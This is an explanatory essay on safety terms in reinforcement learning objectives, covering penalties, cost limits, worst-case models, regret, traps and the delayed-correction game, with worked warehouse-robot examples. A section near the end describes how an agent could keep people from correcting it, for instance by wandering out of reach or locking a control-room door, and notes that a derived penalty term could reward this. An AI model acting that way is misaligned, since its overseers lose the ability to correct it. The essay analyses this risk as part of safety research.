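# Weighing safety against long-run reward in the objectives of uncertain agents

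## What are a safety term and long-run value?

Designers of artificial agents often want an agent to collect as much reward as it can over a long future while doing little harm along the way. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving rewards, has a standard way to combine these goals in one objective. The objective is a sum of long-run value, which represents the reward, and a safety term, which represents the harm. A number called the weight sets how much the two count relative to each other. The sum is easy to calculate if the agent knows how its surroundings respond to its actions. It is hard if the agent has to learn this by acting, and harder still if the agent does not know what its designers would count as harm.

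### The agent, its reward and its horizon

An agent observes a situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. For example, a robot that carries parcels across a warehouse might earn 100 points for each delivery and lose one point for every time step it takes. The route it knows takes 20 steps, so a trip earns 80 points. A side passage it has never used would take 10 steps and earn 90 points if nothing goes wrong. The figures come from *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), in which a delivery robot chooses between a safe road and a direct one.

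A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, for instance "always take the known route". Researchers usually describe the surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function. A world-model is a hypothesis about those probabilities. The long-run value of a policy π, in the form that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give it, is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

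V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now if γ = 0.9, and about nine tenths as much if γ = 0.99.

The horizon is the number of future steps that matter to the agent. An end date or discounting can set it. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) define an effective horizon as the number of steps after which only a chosen small fraction of the total discount weight remains. If that fraction is 1%, the effective horizon is 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps at γ = 0.99.

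The horizon can reverse which route is better. Suppose that each trip through the passage has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, the risk that Baumann and colleagues assign to their direct road. The passage then averages about 89 points a trip, against 80 for the known route. The passage has the higher expected total for up to 22 trips, but the known route does from 23 trips on, because a destroyed robot earns nothing afterwards.

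### What the weight trades

With a safety term the basic objective becomes

J(π) = V(π) − λ · C(π)

where C(π) is the harm that the policy brings in expectation and λ is the weight. In words, λ is the amount of reward that the agent will give up to reduce expected harm by one unit. Let the unit be one toppled shelf, and forget the risk to the robot for a moment. If the robot topples a shelf on one trip in twenty through the passage and never on the known route, a trip through the passage gains 10 points and costs a twentieth of a shelf. At λ = 100 the damage weighs 5 points and the robot goes through. At λ = 300 it weighs 15 and the robot stays out. The choice tips at 200 points per shelf. Kushwaha and colleagues speak of such a weight as a "price", and like any price it depends on the currency: a designer who doubles every reward and leaves λ alone has made shelves half as expensive.

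There are three kinds of safety term. A penalty reduces the reward when the agent does harm or changes the world compared with a baseline action such as doing nothing. A limit leaves the reward unchanged but excludes every policy whose expected harm exceeds a set threshold. Under a worst-case assumption, the agent keeps a set of plausible world-models and picks the policy that does best under whichever model is worst for it.

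All three require the designer to specify more than a number. Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in *Low-impact agency* that a penalty on change needs a default world to compare with, a measure of the difference, and a model good enough to predict it. A limit needs a cost function and a budget. Under suitable conditions it is equivalent to a penalty with the right λ, which is why the two share so much mathematics. For the worst case, the designer has to decide which models count as plausible. In the version by Cohen (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, one parameter widens or narrows this set, and so serves much of the purpose that λ serves elsewhere. The boundaries between the three are not sharp. For example, a designer who worries about the spread of outcomes as well as the average can subtract the variance of the reward, which is a penalty, or cap it, which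 is a limit.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The robot with the shelves knew its odds. Most agents do not, and they can be ignorant in different ways.

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, the chance that remains even when the agent knows its environment perfectly, from epistemic uncertainty, the agent's ignorance of its environment. In Tetris, the shape of the next piece is aleatoric, while a program that has never met the game has epistemic uncertainty about how it works. In the warehouse, a robot with a perfect model would still topple its shelf on one trip in twenty. Its uncertainty about whether the passage ends in an open loading pit is epistemic, because a single look would settle it. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relates the distinction to danger: an agent that has learned enough can avoid an obstacle that stays put,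 but some uncertainty about a partly random hazard remains however long the agent learns.

Combining chance and ignorance into one probability is a mistake when judging safety. Suppose a door closes behind a robot, and the robot thinks it equally likely that the door always opens from inside or that it never does. Averaging these hypotheses into a single model gives a door that opens on half of all tries. In that model, the robot has a 99.9% chance of getting out within ten tries. Under the robot's actual beliefs, the chance is 50%, however many times it tries. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, construct a counter-example showing that a policy can look safe under the averaged model and be unsafe under the beliefs that were averaged.

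Not knowing the true goal is another kind of uncertainty. A crate in the passage is either rubbish or a customer's order, and the robot could learn exactly how it slides, tips and breaks without learning which it is. Researchers study this case with assistance games, in which a human and a machine share one reward function but only the human observes the parameter that determines it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) suggests that in a coding task, the parameter could be the set of tests the finished program has to pass. That paper's environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with ten or so in most earlier work.

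Evidence about the goal comes from people and must be interpreted. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) argues that what a human action reveals depends on the whole policy behind it. For example, if a foreman would have stepped around rubbish instead of kicking it aside, his stepping around the crate does not show that he values it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, put all of this into one model. They treat the transition probabilities, the starting state and the reward function as draws from a prior, and transitions are still random once their probabilities are fixed. Unusually, they interpret the prior as the designer's uncertainty, not the agent's. The designer could in principle write down their preferences given enough time, but nobody has that time, so the designer starts work unsure which specification is right. If that is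 correct, it applies equally to the safety term, C, because somebody has to write that down too.

### Exploration, regret and traps

Exploration is acting to learn, not only to collect reward now. The robot explores when it enters the passage to find out what is there.

The usual measure of a learner's performance is regret. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines regret as the expected value of the best policy for the true environment minus the expected value that the agent gets. If the passage is harmless and the robot makes 30 trips by the old route before it tries the new one, its regret is 300 points. If it never tries the new route, it loses 10 points on every trip. Theorists say that an agent learns its environment when its regret grows more slowly than the horizon, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The robot that never explores fails this standard,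 even though it has never damaged anything.

A trap is a state that permanently destroys long-run value once the agent enters it. The agent's regret then grows in proportion to the horizon, whatever it does next. In Kosoy's example, one action gives a point at every step, and the other leads to a state that gives no points ever again. The loading pit is also a trap. If the known route is the best one and the robot falls in on its first trip, it loses 8,000 points over 100 trips and 80,000 over 1,000.

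Regret includes the loss from entering a trap only if the comparison starts before the agent enters it. Some theoretical results instead compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. In a trap, even the best policy earns nothing, so, as Cohen and colleagues remark, a trapped agent is acting optimally. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, avoid this by starting the agent and its comparison policy in the same state and letting each follow its own path. Their comparison policy is that of a mentor, a trusted supervisor whom the agent can consult.

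Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best, but it does not separate a disappointing agent from a disastrous one. Marklund and colleagues therefore add two reference points. Baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and anything below it is harm. Orthogonal value, usually far lower, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. If a robot knocks over a vase, value drops just below the baseline. In a catastrophe, the agent undoes much of what people had built up, and value drops a good part of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value.

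### Why recovery matters

Moldovan and Abbeel call an environment ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. They describe this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually".

Suppose a wrong turn puts the robot in a bad state. In an ergodic world with finitely many states, some policy leads back in a finite number of steps on average. Each of those steps loses at most the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, so the expected loss from the mistake has a limit that does not grow with the horizon. A 50-step detour that loses 5 points a step loses 250 points in total, which averages 0.25 points per step over 1,000 steps and 0.0025 over 100,000. If the robot does not know the way back, it can search for it, because no attempt can trap it permanently.

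This assumption is stronger than it sounds, because a state includes everything that the model keeps track of. In an ergodic warehouse, some sequence of actions must make a crushed parcel whole again. The agent's horizon must also be long compared with the time it takes to return to an earlier state. The possibility of a 500-step return trip makes practically no difference to an agent that looks 44 steps ahead.

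In a stricter use of the word, Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic when the long-run average along a single life equals the average over many parallel lives. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a coin game in which heads adds 50% to the agent's points and tails takes away 40%. The expected total grows by 5% a round, so an agent that starts with 100 points and stakes them all every round can expect about 13,000 after 100 rounds. The typical result, however, is 50 heads and 50 tails, which leaves the agent with about half a point. Because long-run value is an expectation, it can be high even when nearly every agent ends up with almost nothing.

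Few physical systems are ergodic in any of these senses. A robot helicopter, for example, cannot repair itself after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel object that other authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in problems of practical interest. Plaut and colleagues go further and say that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the learner can recover from any error.

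Without that assumption, the two halves of the objective conflict, because the agent learns what is harmful by acting and cannot undo some of its actions. The robot at the mouth of the passage, for example, is unsure whether there is a pit. With N trips ahead of it, the known route is worth 80N points without discounting. Going in is worth 90N if there is no pit and nothing if there is one. Value alone then favours going in whenever the robot puts the chance of a pit below one in nine, however many trips remain. A safety term lowers this threshold but does not improve the robot's estimate, and with a large enough λ the robot stays out and never improves it. If the robot goes in and there is a pit, it learns this too late to use the information. Exploring at random does not solve the problem either, because, as Kosoy points out, algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every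 trap they encounter.

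## Why not just count harm in the reward?

A designer who wants to avoid harm can give it a negative reward and let the agent maximise total reward. If that works, a separate safety term is redundant or penalises the agent twice for the same harm. This objection is based on the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's proposal that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes.

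### The case for one reward

The robot at the mouth of the passage would go in if it put the chance of a pit below one in nine, because a fall would lose it only its future deliveries. Suppose the designer also adds a penalty of 91,000 points for wrecking the robot, which has 100 trips ahead of it. The known route is then worth 8,000 points, while the passage is worth 9,000 if there is no pit and −91,000 if there is one. The penalty alone lowers the robot's threshold for going in from a one-in-nine chance of a pit to 1%.

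The same calculation gives the value of checking for a pit first. At a 5% chance of a pit, going in blind is worth 4,000 points, so the robot takes the known route and earns 8,000. If it could send in a camera first, it would use the passage in the 95% of cases without a pit and the known route in the rest, for an expected 8,950 points. Checking is therefore worth up to 950 points, and an agent that maximises expected value explores if using the camera takes fewer points than that from its reward. If the designer adds a safety term that subtracts the 91,000 points again, the pit probability above which the robot stays out drops to about 0.5%, and the robot turns down trips that are worth taking under the designer's original reward.

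For which designers do such prices exist? Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give an exact answer. They start from a designer's preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: the designer can rank any two gambles, or is indifferent between them.
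- Transitivity: the rankings contain no cycles.
- Independence: if the designer prefers A to B, mixing both with the same third outcome, in the same proportion, does not change that.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four conditions guarantee a utility for each whole history. To break that utility up into rewards for single steps, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, putting the same step before two different futures multiplies the gap in value between them by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when they can be reproduced by some reward function and a discount that may vary from step to step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a plain sum of rewards suffices only if the preferences also satisfy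 an additivity condition. Otherwise, the agent also needs a multiplier on future rewards.

The ordinary penalty passes this test. If harm adds up step by step, the designer can subtract λ times each step's harm from that step's reward, so V − λC is itself a single reward. The objection therefore applies to any λ that gives harm more weight than the designer actually does.

Counting harm in the reward also assumes that the agent's beliefs are sound. Suppose a robot has no camera and puts a 2% chance on a pit in a passage that is in fact harmless. If a wreck counts as a loss of 91,000 points, the robot never enters and loses 10 points a trip, although it has made no error given its beliefs. How much exploration is right therefore depends on what the agent believed at the start. Bowling and colleagues point to work by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter showing that pure expected-utility maximisation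 can do strictly worse than optimistic behaviour, which is their justification for optimism in exploration.

### Harms without a price

Some reasonable-looking safety rules break the conditions. Suppose a warehouse allows at most one toppled shelf per twenty trips on average. A second passage earns 90 points a trip but topples a shelf every ten trips, so the rule forbids it and the designer has to prefer the known route, which earns 80 points and topples none. If the robot instead tosses a coin before each trip and takes the passage on heads, it averages 85 points and topples one shelf in twenty trips, which the rule permits, so the designer prefers the coin toss to the known route. This violates independence, which requires anyone who prefers the known route to the passage to also prefer it to a coin toss between the two. Bowling and colleagues construct a reversal of this kind for constrained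 MDPs, which are problems with a limit on expected harm, and give a second example that violates continuity.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, shows what goes wrong if a designer tries to include such a limit in a single reward. An agent starts in a left-hand or a right-hand state, and only its next step counts. On the left it can stay, which scores 0 for both reward and safety, or move right, which scores +1 for reward and −1 for safety. On the right it can only stay, which scores +1 for both. The safety score must average at least zero.

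Suppose the agent starts on the left three times in four. Its best permitted policy is then to move right on one third of those occasions, for an average reward of 0.5. If we merge the two objectives into the reward plus λ times the safety score, no value of λ makes this policy the only optimal one. When λ is below 1, the agent always moves and breaks the limit. When λ is above 1, it never moves and earns 0.25. When λ is exactly 1, every policy scores the same, so the agent has no reason to choose the best permitted one. A penalty with the right weight can therefore match the best total achievable under a limit without determining which policy the agent should follow.

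For shelves, this probably counts little against a single reward. A defender can say that the coin-tossing designer is confused, since a broken shelf does the same damage whatever happens on the other trips. Injuries to people are harder to capture in a single reward. Someone who would refuse any added chance of an injury, however large the reward, violates continuity, because no chance is small enough to make them indifferent. Taken literally, though, that attitude would keep every robot switched off, since any movement carries some risk. Completeness may be the hardest condition to defend. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on values such as justice and mercy, which people may be unable to compare at all. A single number can express indifference between two values, but not the inability to compare them.

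*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that the field should keep studying reward but also explore other kinds of objective, including constraints and risk. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) take a stronger position in *Scalar reward is not enough*, arguing that even where a single reward can produce intelligent behaviour, using it to build artificial general intelligence carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical conduct.

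Some apparent exceptions disappear once the state includes more of the history. Suppose chance first gives an agent 0 or 1 point, and the agent then chooses 0 or 1 more, with a penalty on the variance of the total. If it always takes the point, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always picks the opposite of what chance gave it, the total is always 1. When the penalty's weight is above 2, picking the opposite scores higher, but the agent has to remember the first draw to do it. No reward that depends only on the current step can produce this behaviour. Bowling and colleagues, who describe the example, note that the designer can fix this by adding the first draw to the state.

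### Harms that nobody has listed

Even a designer with orderly preferences has to write the reward down. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the example of an agent that earns reward for crossing a room and breaks the furniture because that is the fastest way across. The designer could add penalties for harm to the furniture, the carpet and the cat, but Turner observes that people cannot list everything they want an agent not to do, even though they can often state what they want it to do.

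Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a more practical reason for keeping safety separate from reward. A designer can state a requirement such as "one shelf in twenty trips" and check a robot against it, but cannot work out the right λ from that requirement before training. If λ is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A fixed trade-off also does not keep the agent safe while it learns, even if its final policy is harmless.

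An obvious objection to a separate constraint is that its cost function can be wrong too, so the constraint only moves the problem from the reward to the cost function. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn cost functions from human data just as they learn rewards, and that separating dos from don'ts should make the learning easier. An agent learns little about assembling one product from a reward for assembling another, but a rule against striking people applies to both jobs. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is plausible for common, well-understood hazards, but it does not help with a harm that nobody thought of.

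Impact penalties are meant to cover unlisted harms by discouraging large changes of every kind, but the measure of impact still has to include some knowledge of what people value. Naiff and Goel retell a thought experiment in which an AI discovers that its actions will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If it measures impact by the mass it displaces, killing every human is trivial by comparison.

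A defender of the single reward could also argue that the designer need not know which reward is correct. The agent could treat the reward as another unknown, like the pit, and maximise expected value over all the candidates.

### When the true goal arrives later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, answer this with a delayed-specification game, an assistance game in which the machine starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions. At a random time, the human announces the true one in full, in a single message. Until then, the machine can observe the whole environment but learns nothing more about its goal. Turner and colleagues compare the machine to an Uber driver between customers, who benefits from waiting near many likely pick-ups.

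After the announcement the machine follows the best policy for the true reward, so the question is how it should act beforehand. Turner and colleagues first show, in their Theorem 2.7, that its expected value has two parts. One is the reward it collects while waiting, averaged over all the possible goals, and the other is its ability to pursue those goals from whatever state it is in when the announcement comes. If all states have the same average reward, only this ability matters, and the machine should keep its options open. Only the average reward matters if every state leaves the machine equally able to pursue the goals.

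If the announcement comes with the same probability p at every step, the average wait is 1/p steps. Turner and colleagues recommend this distribution to a designer who knows only the average wait, because it adds the fewest assumptions. It is also memoryless, meaning that the expected further wait after 50 steps without an announcement is the same as at the start, so one fixed policy can be optimal throughout.

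Theorem 2.9 gives that policy. Suppose the machine arrives in state s without having heard anything. With probability p the announcement comes there, and the machine can go on to earn V\*(s), the most that the true goal allows from that state. With probability 1 − p it hears nothing, collects the average reward R̄(s) and carries on. It should therefore act as if its reward were

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E[V\*(s)]

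where E averages over the possible goals. Each extra step of waiting happens only if no announcement has come so far, which adds a factor of 1 − p per step to the ordinary discount. The discount factor becomes (1 − p)γ.

Proposition 3.3 rewrites this as a reward with a penalty. First divide by 1 − p, which changes the scale and nothing else. Then subtract the ability the machine would have had at the same moment under a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The machine's own choices do not affect that quantity, so subtracting it cannot change which policy is best. The result is

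R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) · E[V\*(baseline state) − V\*(s)]

This has the form V − λC. The harm C is the lost ability to pursue goals that might turn out to be the true one, and λ is p/(1 − p), the odds that the correction arrives at a given step. Here the safety term follows from maximising expected value, so someone who defends using a single reward has no reason to reject it. The designer can set λ by estimating how soon somebody will correct the agent.

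### How large is the derived weight?

The table below shows results for three values of p, with γ = 0.99. The horizon uses the same 1% cut-off as before. The last column shows the penalty at each step for an action that permanently lowers the reward the agent can get, averaged over the possible goals, by one point per step.

| Chance of correction per step (p) | Average wait | Weight p/(1 − p) | Discount (1 − p)γ | Horizon | Penalty per step |
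|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.0101 | 0.9801 | 230 steps | 1.01 points |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.111 | 0.891 | 40 steps | 11.1 points |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 1 | 0.495 | 7 steps | 100 points |

Even a weight of 0.0101 can matter, because it multiplies a long-run value. Suppose the robot can crush the crate of unknown contents to clear a shorter route. Crushing it gains 2 points a step on average until the foreman says what the crate was, and loses 1 point a step afterwards. At γ = 0.99, losing one point a step forever adds up to 100 points, so a weight of 0.0101 turns this permanent loss into a penalty of about one point at every step. At p = 0.01, the robot should crush the crate, since the gain of 2 exceeds the penalty of 1.01. At p = 0.1, the penalty is 11.1 and the robot should leave the crate alone.

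More frequent correction raises the weight because the robot has less time to benefit from the short cut and sooner needs whatever the crate contained. It also shortens the horizon, because rewards under the provisional goal stop when the true goal arrives, so the agent is unlikely to receive distant ones. The agent still considers lasting damage far into the future because V\* uses the original discount. At p = 0.1, it plans 40 steps ahead for its provisional goal and 459 steps ahead for whatever goal comes next.

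Turner's thesis repeats the formula, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that the weight goes to infinity as p goes to zero and that an agent becomes more conservative the later it expects correction. This is a slip, because the odds p/(1 − p) go to zero with p. This is consistent with Theorem 2.7, which shows that if the correction never comes, the agent can do no better than maximise average reward.

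An agent that nobody will ever correct gets no reason from this derivation to keep its options open, even though its mistakes would last the longest. All its caution must then come from the average reward, and so depends on how well the designer guessed the range of possible goals.

### The gridworld test

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in two small gridworlds, in which an agent moves between squares and earns a point for each step it spends on a goal square. In Options, the shortest route pushes a crate into a corner where the agent cannot retrieve it. In Damage, a person paces across the agent's path. The experimenters compared an agent that maximised only the goal reward with one that used attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. After ten steps they revealed a "true" goal that neither agent had seen,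 and scored each agent on its reward up to then plus the best it could still achieve.

Turner and colleagues drew 1,000 true goals at random. In Options, the AUP agent scored higher on 780 of them, and its average lead over all 1,000 was 15.59 points. In Damage, it scored higher on 493, which is no better than chance, with an average lead of 1.22 points and a median of −0.03. They say they do not know why the two gridworlds differ.

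Turner and colleagues also tried a goal that rewards reaching the square and deducts 2 points for the side effect. The AUP agent led by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. These leads are so large partly because the discount factor is 0.996, which makes one point per step forever worth 250 points. As they concede, the result is unsurprising, since AUP's inventors designed it to pass this kind of test. The result for the goal with every sign reversed, which rewards the side effect, is more telling. The AUP agent trailed by only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage, so its caution lost it few points even when the designer turned out to want the opposite.

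The experiment supports the scoring rule more than the formula for λ. The AUP agent had a fixed weight of 0.01, and the correction always came at step 10 instead of with a constant probability. AUP also penalises both gains and losses in ability, whereas the derived term rewards gains. Turner and colleagues ran a variant that penalised gains and rewarded losses, and it behaved just as AUP did up to the correction. But its sign is the reverse of the derived term's, so no agent in the experiment optimised the objective that the theory recommends.

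### What the model leaves out

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a real designer would find it hard to specify the distribution over possible goals. They do not derive AUP or any other existing method as a solution to their game, and they describe the choice of baseline as still "more of an art than a science". A designer who knew the right objective would also still need to work out how to train an agent to have it, which they consider the harder problem.

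The game's most important assumption for safety is that nothing the agent does affects when the correction arrives. Real agents can affect this. A robot that wanders to the far end of the site is harder for the foreman to reach, and one that locks the control-room door may never receive his correction. In the game, neither action would delay the correction, so the mathematics includes no penalty for either.

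The derived term can even reward such behaviour, because it rewards the agent for being able to achieve more than it could under the baseline policy, and an agent that no one can interrupt can achieve a great deal. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent which shares its environment with people may prevent them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective. An agent that reasoned as the game assumes would have some reason not to do this, because it learns from the announcement which goal to pursue. But if a designer computes the reward once, with p fixed at 0.1, and trains an agent on it, the agent keeps receiving the bonus for its options even after it has made interruption impossible and the true value of p has fallen to zero.

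## How do the planning horizon and the form of the safety term change an agent's caution?

In the delayed-correction game, the chance of correction per step determines both the safety term's weight and the planning horizon. Most designers choose the two separately. The same weight can then keep an agent cautious on a short task but leave it reckless on a long one, or the reverse, depending on the form of the safety term.

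### Two jobs

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent has a safe job that pays 1 point a step, and N steps remain. It can switch now to a new job, which pays 2 points a step if it is good. Suppose first that the agent can recover from a bad job: it loses 20 points in one step and spends the other N − 1 steps back in the safe job. If it puts the chance of a bad job at 60%, trying is worth

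0.4 · 2N + 0.6 · (−20 + N − 1) = 1.4N − 12.6

points on average. Staying is worth N, so trying gains 0.4N − 12.6, which is positive from N = 32 on. A bad job sets the agent back 21 points at any horizon, whereas a good one brings an extra point for every remaining step, so a longer horizon makes the agent bolder.

If a bad job is a trap that pays 0 forever, trying is worth 0.8N, 0.2N less than staying, so the agent never tries. With the same trap but a 10% chance of a bad job, trying is worth 0.8N more than staying, so the agent always tries. As with the robot and the pit, the decision depends only on the odds, not on the number of steps left.

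A penalty can change this, depending on how the designer applies it. Suppose that in the 10% case the agent loses 1,000 points once, on entering the trap. The expected deduction is 100 points, so trying gains 0.8N − 100, and the agent tries only if N exceeds 125. With discounting and no end date, the total weight of all future steps, 1/(1 − γ), replaces N, and the agent tries only if γ exceeds 0.992. An engineer who raises γ from 0.99 to 0.995, perhaps only to make the agent plan further ahead, therefore removes its caution without changing the penalty.

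If the designer instead deducts λ for every step spent in the trap, trying gains (0.8 − 0.1λ)N, which is negative at every horizon once λ exceeds 8. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses the same construction, in which an unsafe state leads only back to itself and gives a reward of −C at each step. The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action, which is the highest reward r_max for H steps and then −C forever, with the worst outcome of a safe action, which is the lowest reward r_min forever. The agent therefore avoids unsafe actions if C is greater than (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max. With rewards between 1 and 2 and a crash 50 steps away, C has to exceed 192 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 the agent needs no penalty, because it already gives enough weight to the future rewards it would lose.

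That guarantee assumes that an unsafe action is certain to end badly. When the trap is only a possibility, the λ needed in the two-jobs example is 1/q − 2, where q is the chance of a bad job. This is 98 when q is 1% and 998 when q is 0.1%, so no finite penalty deters the agent at every probability. A very large penalty can also slow learning, as *ROSARL* (2023) warns.

A 1% cap on the chance of entering the trap rules out the attempt at any N, because that chance is 10% no matter how many steps remain.

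Suppose the agent can give up 5 points for a test that reveals whether the new job is good. It then takes the new job in nine cases out of ten and keeps the safe one in the tenth, for an expected total of 1.9N − 5 points. Trying the new job blind gives 1.8N, so the test is better once N exceeds 50, even without a safety penalty. The agent that puts the chance of a bad job at 60% would never try the job blind, but it takes the test from N = 13 on. A long horizon therefore makes a plain reward-maximiser more careful about traps if it has a safe way to detect them.

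### Limits on harm

The standard way to write a cost budget is the constrained Markov decision process. Its textbook is Eitan Altman's of 1999, which Routledge, the publisher, describes as dealing with a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, give the version with an end date:

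maximise E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ] subject to E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T ] ≤ d₀

Here c is the cost of each step and d₀ is the budget. The agent incurs costs in individual states, but the limit applies to the whole trajectory. Satija and colleagues point out that this makes the problem much harder than an ordinary MDP.

Suppose each step in the trap has a cost of 1 unit and the expected total cost may not exceed a budget of 5. The expected cost of trying is 0.1N, so the agent may always try if N is at most 50. At longer horizons it must randomise, trying with probability at most 50/N. Its average gain is then at most 0.8N · 50/N, or 40 points, however long the horizon. This agent becomes more reluctant to try as N increases, while the one-off penalty has the opposite effect. If the designer instead assigns a cost of 1 unit to entering the trap and none to staying there, the expected cost equals the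 chance of entering and does not depend on the horizon.

Because the budget is an average, safety in one situation can offset harm in another. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this with its left-hand and right-hand states. An agent that starts on the left nine times in ten may make the harmful move on one ninth of those occasions, but if it starts there half the time or less, it may make the move every time, even though the left-hand state itself is the same. Similarly, a company that sets one budget for a whole fleet of robots could meet it while its few robots in crowded warehouses take large risks.

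*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages, an agent with K constraints never has to randomise in more than K states. Even so, Szepesvári thinks it is hard to persuade customers and engineers to accept randomised decisions, because they want decisions they can reproduce and explain. But checking whether any policy without randomness meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly for every large problem.

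Randomizing also weakens the 1% cap in the two-jobs example. Under the cap, the agent may not try with certainty, but it may try with probability one in ten. If it draws against trying and applies the same cap afresh at the next step, it may draw again. After 20 steps of this, the chance that it has tried is 88%, and the chance that it is in the trap is 8.8%. To prevent this, a designer has to make the agent count the risks it has already taken.

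A cap on probability is called a chance constraint, an idea that goes back to Abraham Charnes and William Cooper in 1959. For a total cost C it has the form

P( C > c ) ≤ δ

where c is the threshold and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. The horizon enters through the period that the constraint covers. A limit of 1% per trip allows a 63% chance of at least one accident in 100 trips. A limit of 1% on all 100 trips together allows only about 0.01% per trip.

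Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider chance constraints suitable for harms that either happen or do not, such as a collision, but not for harms that vary in size, because the constraints don't measure how far a harm exceeds the threshold. In their example, one controller costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. Suppose a robot compares them by the smallest cost that each controller exceeds at most 30% of the time. That cost is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so the robot picks the second, despite its 20% chance of costing ten billion.

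### Variance and the worst outcomes

Harry Markowitz introduced the variance penalty into finance in 1952 to balance the return on a portfolio against its risk. For an agent whose total reward is R, the objective is

E[R] − λ · Var[R]

In the two-jobs example with a 10% chance of the trap, an agent that tries gets R = 2N with probability 0.9 and R = 0 otherwise. The variance of R is 0.36N², so trying scores 0.8N − 0.36λN² more than refusing. The penalty grows with N² and the gain in expected reward only with N, so the penalty is larger at long horizons. At λ = 0.01, the agent tries up to N = 222 and refuses from N = 223 on. Doubling every reward has a similar effect, because it doubles the mean and quadruples the variance. If the penalty is instead on the standard deviation, which is 0.6N here, the agent's choice does not depend on the horizon. It tries if the penalty's weight is below 4/3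 and refuses if the weight is above 4/3.

The variance penalty also applies to outcomes that are better than expected. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is better under one disturbance and equal under the others, but its costs vary more. The mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and about 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimizes this sum chooses the worse controller.

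Variance also makes optimisation difficult. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding the policy with the highest mean under a variance limit is NP-hard in some cases. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the problem of maximising mean total reward minus a variance penalty over a finite horizon as still lacking an efficient method.

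Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad end. Its formula for a continuous range of outcomes is

CVaR_α(R) = E[ R | R is in the worst fraction α of outcomes ]

With α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the worst outcome. To calculate it, the agent starts with the worst outcome and adds the next worst until their probabilities total α, counting only part of the last outcome if necessary. At α = 0.25, the worst quarter of the new job consists of 10 percentage points of probability in the trap and 15 in a good job, for an average of 1.2N. This is more than N, so the agent tries the new job. At any α below 0.2 it refuses, and the horizon again makes no difference.

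CVaR can also be too cautious. In the recoverable version, a bad job costs the agent 21 points in all, and the chance of a bad job is again 10%. An agent with α = 0.1 considers only the cases where the job is bad. It would get N − 21 points in those cases and N by refusing, so it refuses. It does so even with a million steps left, when accepting would risk 21 points for a 90% chance of gaining a million.

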